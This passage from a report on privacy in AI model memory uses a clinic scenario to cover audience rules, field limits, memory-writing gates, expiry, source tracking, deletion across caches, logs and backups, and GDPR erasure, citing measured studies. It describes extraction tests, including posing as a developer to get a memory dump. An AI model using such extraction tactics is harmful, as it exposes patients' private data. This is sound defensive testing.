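| Nurse | Allowed | Allowed |
| Receptionist | Blocked | Allowed |
| Nurse and receptionist | Blocked | Allowed |
| Nurse, receptionist and billing clerk | Blocked | Blocked |

In the third row, the assistant can't use the address because the receptionist is present and didn't already have access to it, although the nurse did. Adding a person to a conversation can reduce what the assistant may use but never increase it, so the nurse can still recall the flu clinic's new date in private after agreeing it in a group.

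If the software can't establish who is present, it uses only public items. When someone asks for a blocked entry by name, the software returns the same "not found" message it gives for an entry that doesn't exist, so the reply doesn't reveal that the clinic has a record.

Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant with one owner, who belongs to every audience and can therefore recall everything. The rule still works for the clinic's assistant, but that assistant has many users and no such owner, so nobody can automatically see all the memories.

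### Why none of 79 tests failed

Liu tested the rule in 79 made-up scenarios, including attempts to get private facts in a shared conversation. In each scenario, Liu checked the exact text that the software had assembled for the model and found no forbidden facts.

Liu acknowledges that the result of zero holds by construction. A fact is forbidden if anyone in the conversation is outside its audience, and the software excludes facts under the same condition. If the code follows the rule and the audience labels are right, a forbidden fact can't appear, whichever model the assistant uses.

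The comparison was equally predictable because the version without the rule was a hypothetical system, defined as supplying all the relevant facts, including the forbidden ones. The result therefore doesn't show how much better the rule would perform than an ordinary memory system.

The test was still worth running because a search function could have skipped the check and let a forbidden fact through. The software also allowed the permitted facts in all 79 scenarios, so it didn't keep forbidden facts out by blocking everything. It fell back to public items in all 16 cases that required it. But Liu calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from made-up conversations with correctly identified participants.

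### What the audience rule costs

The rule blocks some useful sharing. A night nurse can't retrieve a note from a conversation between the day nurse and the doctor, even if she needs it to treat the patient. The rule can also block information that everyone present already knows. If the day nurse tells two colleagues the same news separately, the software records two audiences, and neither includes both colleagues. When all three meet in a group conversation, the assistant can't use either copy. Liu accepts this limitation because combining the audiences would require the software to infer who knows what, and a wrong inference could cause a leak.

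A clinic can reduce the loss by keeping handover notes in the patient record, where its normal access rules apply, rather than in the assistant's memory.

Mistakes about who is present have more serious consequences. If the nurse and the receptionist both use the front desk's login, the software treats them as one person and gives their conversations the same audience. A nurse who moves to billing still belongs to the audiences of her old conversations, so the clinic should check her current permissions as well as the recorded audience. Lin and colleagues propose testing this with three versions of the same history, in which a coworker keeps access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it.

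Merged summaries are the hardest case. If one paragraph combines facts from conversations with different audiences, and nothing records which conversation each sentence came from, the software can't check each fact separately. Liu's system withholds these summaries from everyone except the owner. At a clinic with no owner, the equivalent would be withholding them from everyone.

The clinic could instead record the sources of each summary and show it only to people who are allowed to see all of them. This would also hide the parking advice from the receptionist, because the note combined it with Maria's house number. Storing the two as separate notes would let the receptionist see the parking advice.

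### Surplus data with a correct label

An audience label shows who may see an item, not whether the clinic needed to collect it. If the software saves Maria's address from the nurse's question about blood pressure and labels it correctly, the rule still allows the address in all the nurse's later private conversations. It could appear in a letter she is writing about another patient.

The label can even make over-collected data available to more people. Suppose the nurse asks for the blood pressure in a group conversation with the receptionist. The assistant fetches the whole record, including the address, and the software labels everything from that conversation as available to both of them. Neither of them saw the address, and the database hides it from the receptionist's account, but the rule now lets the assistant give it to her.

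To prevent this, the clinic should label data from a tool with the permissions of the system it came from, and use the conversation's audience only to restrict access further. The receptionist would then be unable to see the address, regardless of who was in the conversation when the assistant fetched it.

### Testing with more than one user

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses a test suited to over-collected data. It gives each made-up user nine private identifying details, plus facts based on a privacy survey. Some facts are private for one user but not another, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of sensitive subjects. The researchers put the details in files with ordinary names, such as a half-finished loan application called "form.txt", which an agent might open during another task.

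The test then checks whether the agent opened the file and whether the private detail reached the memory writer, the user's own memory or another user's memory. It does not check whether the detail appears in a later answer, but the later tasks in the clinic's longer test can check that.

The clinic should test permitted requests as well as forbidden ones. *Securing the Agent* (2026) uses three made-up organisations, with 300 requests for documents the user may see and 300 for documents belonging to another organisation. If the clinic runs several agents, it should also search the messages they send each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists these messages among the pathways that output-only audits miss.

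Some tests should have two people using the assistant at the same time. The 2023 ChatGPT fault depended on when requests arrived, so testing one account after another could have missed it. To test the cache, the clinic can have the nurse and the receptionist make the same request a few seconds apart, then repeat the test in the reverse order.

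## Limiting what is kept and deleting every copy

Every copy of Maria Keller's address in the assistant's stores came from one broad database request. The clinic can intervene at that request and at several later points, but the longer it waits, the more copies it has to find.

### Before the data reaches memory

The database tool can reject the asterisk, which requests every field, and return only the fields approved for the task. If the clinic rents its model, this is the only control in this sequence that keeps the address from the vendor, because the others act after the model has read it. The clinic can put the check in the tool or between the tool and the model. Kochar and colleagues suggest interceptors, control points that can inspect and change MCP traffic.

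The drawback is that the assistant misses things nobody thought to list, such as a note that today's reading came from a faulty monitor. If staff often have to ask again, the list is probably too short. If the control fails, a field that isn't on the list appears in a tool result.

After the assistant answers, its software can drop the tool result and keep only the answer. The address then can't appear in the referral letter that the nurse requests next. If the software drops the result before the memory writer runs, the address can't reach that either. The assistant may have to query the database again for a follow-up question, which takes time and adds to the trace. To check this control, the clinic can capture a request from late in a session and search it for the address.

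### Rules for writing to memory

A purpose rule requires the memory writer to specify an approved reason before saving anything. Approved reasons could include "how this nurse likes her letters laid out" but not "might be useful later". The memory writer would not save an address fetched during a blood pressure query, because no approved reason would apply.

Kochar and colleagues built a prototype travel assistant that normally saved each trip to the user's profile and logged the interaction. When the user had set a privacy preference, the server blocked both writes, and the user still received the same itinerary. In a second prototype, websites that honoured the preference stopped logging the assistant's visits, but the model provider's own log hardly changed.

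The rule can reduce usefulness if a language model decides what to keep. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) tested gates that decide after each session whether to store anything from it. The 20 simulated users had some conversations that belonged to long projects and others that were one-off questions.

| Gate and model | Useful sessions discarded (%) | One-off sessions stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
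| Tracks the user's projects, Qwen3-14B | 11.5 | 28.0 |
| Tracks the user's projects, GPT-5 mini | 1.8 | 65.2 |
| Reads summaries of recent sessions, Qwen3-14B | 71.5 | 0.8 |

The gates that tracked projects also tended to keep storing sessions after a project had ended. With a perfect gate, memory systems limited to 200 entries kept more of the useful information because one-off sessions no longer pushed it out. Storing less can therefore improve an assistant, but these gates were too inaccurate to provide much of that benefit. They also selected sessions for usefulness, not privacy, so a session worth remembering could still contain an address.

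For the clinic, a fixed rule that keeps all data from the patient database out of the memory writer would be more dependable. Staff would lose little, since they can look in the patient's record. The clinic can test the rule by planting a value in the database and checking an export of the memory store. If the value appears there, the rule has failed.

A second rule can exclude facts about anyone other than the user by default. It would protect Maria, who has no account, and her brother, whom her record lists as an emergency contact. It would also stop the assistant from saving harmless facts, such as which colleague is on leave. Names and patient numbers in an export are signs that the rule has failed, but "the house behind the pharmacy" identifies someone without either, so a person has to read some entries. Another proposal, from In and colleagues, is to let users approve each memory before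 the software saves it. This helps users protect their own data, but at the clinic the nurse would be the one approving the storage of Maria's data.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits the damage from any entry that passes the other checks. It also removes entries that staff still find useful, so the clinic needs a way to renew them for a stated reason. A size limit can't replace an expiry date, because a memory that drops its oldest entry only when it reaches 200 entries could keep an address for years if few people use the assistant.

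Derived copies should inherit the earliest expiry date among their sources. Suppose a note with Maria's address expires on 30 June, and on 29 June the software copies the address into a summary with its own 90-day limit. Unless the summary inherits the note's expiry date, the address stays until 27 September. The clinic can test for this by exporting the store after an expiry date and searching for the value that should have been deleted.

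Labeling a setting "temporary" doesn't specify when the data will be deleted. Kochar and colleagues found that temporary chat modes keep data for 24 hours at Perplexity and 30 days at Anthropic. Only 40% of the settings and actions they found in 30 AI products had a documented default.

### Recording where each copy came from

A derived copy should carry a list of its sources, so that a deletion that starts from Maria's record also finds the parking note.

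The software can estimate which sources influenced a note, or it can list everything the memory writer was given. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) compared these approaches. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write notes and summaries from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched the remaining files, notes and embeddings.

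| What the deletion covered | Secrets recovered (of 71) |
|---|---|
| The message, by ordinary database deletion | 70 |
| The message, by destroying its encryption key | 67 |
| The message and the notes that the software guessed came from it | 13 |
| The message and every note written with it in view, directly or through an earlier note | 0 |

In the 13 cases, what survived was the subject of the secret, for example that somebody had a new door code.

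The last method also works on backups. The software computes each note's encryption key from the keys of all its sources, so destroying one message's key makes every note derived from it unreadable, wherever the copies are. This works only if nobody has an older copy of the secret key material, so a clinic that backs up its keys along with its data would lose this protection.

The method also destroys innocent notes that the model happened to write with the message in view. If a note draws on *f* messages and the clinic deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the note survives is roughly:

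(1 − *p*)ᶠ

When the clinic deletes 1% of messages, a note drawn from 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and a note drawn from 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, notes written from whole sessions and earlier summaries drew on 181.5 messages on average, and deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of those notes. When the model saw only four messages at a time, deleting 1% destroyed 3.8% of the notes.

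Those short-window notes also led to better answers, and rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages restored answer quality in both designs. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may copy secrets at a different rate. A note with an empty source list is a sign that the recording has failed.

### Storing key facts instead of conversations

A summary contains less than the conversation it came from, so summarising can seem to protect privacy. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it does. They planted three canaries in each of 500 histories from LongMemEval, a set of long chat records with questions about the user. Each canary was a sentence such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", with a code drawn from about 5.6 billion possibilities.

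They stored each history as the user's raw messages, as key personal facts, or as one sentence per session. They then tried to extract the canaries by asking for the code, asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who wanted a dump of the memory. An extraction counted only if the assistant repeated the code exactly. They measured usefulness by the share of ordinary questions about the user that the assistant answered correctly.

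| Model and histories | Measure | Raw messages (%) | Key facts (%) | One sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 500 | Canaries extracted | 73 | 29 | 27 |
| | Questions answered | 57 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 | Canaries extracted | 70 | 28 | 2 |
| | Questions answered | 59 | 54 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 | Canaries extracted | 68 | 24 | 8 |
| | Questions answered | 63 | 51 | 48 |

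Keeping only key facts cut extraction by about 60% on the two main models and lowered the share of correct answers by about five percentage points. The pattern also held for Gemma on 50 histories from LoCoMo, another set of long conversations.

The figures are averages over searches that returned one, three or six stored items. With raw messages and Gemma, returning six items instead of one raised correct answers from 46% to 66%, but also raised extraction from 47% to about 90%. With key facts, returning more items made almost no difference on LongMemEval. But on LoCoMo's longer histories, extraction rose from 20% to 34% as the search returned more, so returning more items may also increase extraction for a clinic with months of notes.

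GPT-4o-mini never revealed a code to the supposed developer, whatever the memory contained, but it did answer the plainer questions. It would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the aggressive request.

### Five ways of deleting a canary

Summaries make deletion harder. Chen and colleagues compared five procedures, then repeated the extraction attempts. The table gives the results for memory that stored key facts.

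| Procedure | What the software did | Gemma, still recoverable (%) | GPT-4o-mini, still recoverable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Nothing, as a control | 21 | 20 |
| Raw record only | Removed the canary from the original text but left the summaries and old embeddings | 21 | 22 |
| Re-summarising | Cleaned the original, then wrote new summaries from it | 0 | 0 |
| Full purge | Removed the canary from every layer, recalculated the embeddings and dropped empty entries | 0 | 0 |
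| Redaction | Replaced the canary with a marker in every layer and recalculated the embeddings | 0 | 0 |

About 20% of the canaries in the second row were recoverable before anyone deleted anything, because the summariser had already dropped most of the others. Deleting the raw record made no measurable difference to that 20%, so the row does not mean that deletion worked four times out of five. When memory held only raw messages, the same procedure removed every canary.

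The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The deletion test used only 50 histories, and if each history counts as one run, a true failure rate of up to about 6% would be compatible with seeing no failures. The paper's confidence intervals run from zero to zero because they were computed by resampling the results, which were all zeros. All three successful procedures also removed an exact string that the researchers knew, and the test then looked for that string. The results show that the code removed the string, but not that it would find a reworded fact.

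When the code was redacted, the model didn't fill in the blank from the surrounding text, but nobody could guess one code out of billions. "Maria has [REDACTED] and attends dialysis on Tuesdays" would be much easier to complete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real requests concern facts that can be reworded, and that they didn't test what embeddings and caches retain.

### A random code and a diagnosis

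The 60% reduction may also depend on the canary. A summariser designed to extract key personal facts should be more likely to keep a diagnosis than a session token, which contains no information about the user.

The paper's appendix supports this suspicion. Chen and colleagues separated facts that an answer could reword from facts that needed the exact string. For Gemma, replacing raw messages with key facts barely changed recall of facts that could be reworded, from about 44% to 43%. Recall of exact strings fell from about 40% to 37%, and to 32% with one-sentence summaries. The small loss of usefulness is therefore bad for someone like Maria, because a memory that can still answer questions about her still contains facts about her.

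Random strings can survive too if they look worth keeping. Ameur and colleagues planted secrets that contained random numbers but presented them as things like door codes, and their largest model copied 60 of the 71 exactly into its notes. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so the wording of the secrets may not explain all of the difference in results. ChatGPT also stored nearly all of the health details in the *FORGETMENOT* audit.

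The clinic is probably still better off keeping key facts than raw records. Key facts may well leave out a national ID number, which resembles a random code, but the clinic shouldn't count on them to leave out a patient's street or kidney disease. If it tests with a planted random code, it should plant an invented diagnosis beside it.

### Deleting Maria's address

Suppose Maria asks the clinic to remove her address from the assistant. The clinic keeps the address in her medical record, where it belongs, but has to find and delete everything the software made from it. It should first stop the assistant from saving anything about her, so that no new copies appear in the meantime. Before deleting anything, it should also list who may have seen the address, because the deletion will destroy some of the evidence.

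| Copy | Who controls it | How to delete it | What the clinic can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The clinic or its memory supplier | Delete the note and everything that lists it as a source | Export and search the whole store, including its history |
| Summaries | Whoever holds the memory or conversation | Rewrite them from the remaining sources | Read the new text |
| Embeddings | Whoever runs the index | Remove the entries and rebuild the index | Search the index files as well as the search results |
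| Caches | The clinic for saved database results, the vendor for prompt caches | Clear the clinic's entries and let the vendor's expire | Confirm that a repeated query reaches the database; rely on the vendor's documents for the rest |
| Conversation history | The clinic or the vendor | Delete the session, or the tool result within it | List the stored items, including optional tool outputs |
| Traces | The clinic and its tracing and error-reporting suppliers | Delete the runs, error reports and saved test cases | Search for the address and the patient number |
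| Vendor logs | The vendor | Request deletion, or wait for the retention period to end | Written confirmation only |
| Backups | The clinic and each supplier | Destroy the keys, or let the backups expire and repeat the deletion after any restore | Restore one backup in isolation and search it |

The delete function in memory software may leave a copy behind. Ameur and colleagues ran Mem0 on 60 messages and deleted 20 memories on request. Six secrets were still in its history database afterwards, because version 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory there. In another test, deleted messages remained in unused parts of the database file. Some embeddings were only marked as deleted, and the researchers could use these embeddings to pick out the true sentence from 100 candidates for 26 of 35 secrets.

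A merged note needs more care than a simple one. The clinic can delete the sentence about number 14 and keep the advice to park behind the pharmacy. But if the software used the merged note to write a weekly summary, it has to repair the note before it rewrites the summary. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) treats this ordering and repairs that fail their checks as central difficulties. An assistant that stores nothing avoids this problem, and *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) uses such an assistant as its best case for deletion.

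### Checking that the address has gone

Asking the assistant for the address is a natural check, but it can mislead in both directions.

A refusal to reveal a deleted fact proves little, because someone may still be able to infer it by combining the surviving records. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 invented secrets in long conversations. For each secret, at least one message stated it and others only implied it. A contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and dinner records might name the owner's spouse. The researchers deleted the messages that stated the secret, along with everything derived from them. When they gave a model all the remaining clues, it still identified 85% to 99% of the secrets in multiple-choice questions, depending on the memory system and model. It identified far fewer when it relied on the assistant's own search, including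 only 17% to 29% in one system that searches whole sessions.

After a language model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be recovered from the clues. These figures apply to someone who already knows which records to combine, and a curious receptionist would not know that. The clinic should still read the remaining notes near Maria's, in case one places her visit right after the pharmacy and another mentions the only house there with a ramp.

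A correct answer can also mislead if the assistant guessed it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used the control that *FORGETMENOT* lacked. For each invented secret, it compared an agent that had received the secret and then deleted the original message with an otherwise identical agent that had never received it. One direct question recovered the secret from the first agent in 68.0% of cases in one set of 200 and 64.0% in another, but never from the second agent.

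Those rates come from an extreme case, because the benchmark's summary contained every message word for word. Recovery fell to zero when the software deleted or rebuilt every summary that listed the message as a source, but the benchmark was designed so that its source lists were complete.

Asking for the address can also put it back into memory if the memory writer saves the reply. In one test by Saleh and colleagues, letting a Qwen model's software save the recovered secret raised later recall from 64 of 76 cases to all 76, although two other models showed no consistent effect. The clinic should therefore turn off memory saving before it asks.

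To stop the deleted address from being saved again, the clinic can keep a fingerprint of it, which is a code calculated from the address with a secret key. The software checks each new entry against the fingerprint and rejects a match, so the clinic can block the address without keeping it. The filter that Saleh and colleagues tested blocked every attempt to save the exact secret again, but it didn't catch variations, so "14 Alder Ln" would get through. It also didn't affect copies already in memory.

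### After somebody has read it

Deleting the note won't help if the receptionist has already told her brother where Maria lives. The same is true of a printed route, a forwarded email, or a log that a vendor has handed to a court. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their encryption method, which has no effect on anything copied out of the system before the request.

The clinic can still limit the harm by telling Maria quickly, so she can take precautions. It can also ask recipients to delete what they received and keep a record of their replies, though it usually can't check their phones or their memories. Access logs can show who opened a trace, and the assistant's answers can show who received the address, so the clinic needs to list these people before it starts deleting.

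### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a controller erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies, for example, when the controller no longer needs the data for its purpose, when it has processed the data unlawfully, or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on and no other legal ground applies. A person can also object to the processing, and the controller must then erase the data unless it has overriding legitimate grounds. Under Article 12, the controller must normally tell the person what it has done within one month, but it can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

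The right has five main exceptions. A controller may keep data to the extent necessary for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, or a task in the public interest or under official authority
- public health
- public-interest archiving, research or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

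The clinic could probably refuse to erase Maria's medical record, since national law often requires clinics to keep such records for years. It would struggle to justify keeping a house number in a parking note under that law. It could more plausibly rely on the exception for legal claims if Maria might sue over the disclosure, but that exception covers only the evidence a claim needs, which may be only the event log. Maria may want the evidence kept too, and Article 18 lets her ask the clinic to restrict the use of certain data instead of erasing it.

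Article 19 requires the clinic to tell each recipient of Maria's data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Maria asks, the clinic must also tell her who the recipients are.

Regulators' recent guidance on agents makes a narrow search hard to defend. The AEPD counts logs as a kind of memory, so a clinic that checks only the assistant's memory page would miss a store that the regulator has specifically identified. The clinic also cannot excuse old copies by showing that nobody misused them, because the AEPD's concern about excessive retention includes authorised use. The ICO warns about overly broad purposes, which would weaken one of the main grounds for erasure because the clinic could always claim that it still needs the data.

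### People who don't know the data is there

Maria can ask for deletion only if she suspects that the assistant has her address. She asked the clinic for treatment, and nothing she saw would suggest that a parking note contains her house number. Her brother is in a weaker position, because he may never have dealt with the clinic.

Kochar and colleagues found 788 settings and actions in the products they audited, including 73 deletion controls. These are for users, administrators and developers, so they don't help Maria and her brother, who are none of those.

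Other GDPR rights help only partly. Article 15 lets Maria ask the clinic what data it holds about her, but a search for her full name would miss entries under "M. Keller". Article 14 requires a controller to tell people when it has obtained their data from someone else, with exceptions such as when telling them would take disproportionate effort. A clinic that doesn't know what its assistant stored can't give accurate information under either article.

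The clinic therefore has to look for surplus data without waiting for a request. Article 17 obliges the controller to erase data as well as giving the person a right to erasure, and the storage limitation principle applies even if nobody complains. The best place to start is the event log, which staff can use each week to list the runs in which the database returned more fields than the task allowed. They can then trace those records through the stores. This would find Maria's address in October, months before the receptionist asks about her route.

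### Evidence an assessor should ask for

| Evidence | What should cause concern |
|---|---|
| The approved fields for each common task, with tool results from a random sample of real runs | The supplier chose the sample, or shows only the assistant's answers |
| The rule for writing to memory, with a list of rejected entries | The rule has never rejected anything |
| A full export of memory, showing each entry's owner, purpose, sources and expiry date | Entries with no sources, or summaries that outlive them |
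| Results for planted values, including a random code, an invented diagnosis and an ordinary-looking street | Only random codes, or only searches for exact wording |
| A deletion test on a made-up patient, with searches of every store before and after | No proof that the value was in the store before the deletion |
| Searches of database files, history tables and index files after deletion | Only a message saying that the deletion succeeded |
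| The same questions put to a system that never held the data | No such comparison, or a comparison system that gives correct answers |
| The assistant's full replies in the deletion test | Only scores. In *AfterDeleteBench*, the scoring software reported no recoveries for two models whose replies contained the secret in about three-quarters of cases |
| A test restore of a backup, and the list of deletions to repeat after a real one | Old encryption keys stored with the backup |
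| A dated list of every company that holds a copy, with its retention period and any confirmation of deletion | One vendor's general privacy policy |
| Records of who saw disclosed data and whom the clinic informed | The clinic deleted the logs before identifying the recipients |
| Deletions that the clinic began without a request | None, although the event log shows over-collection |
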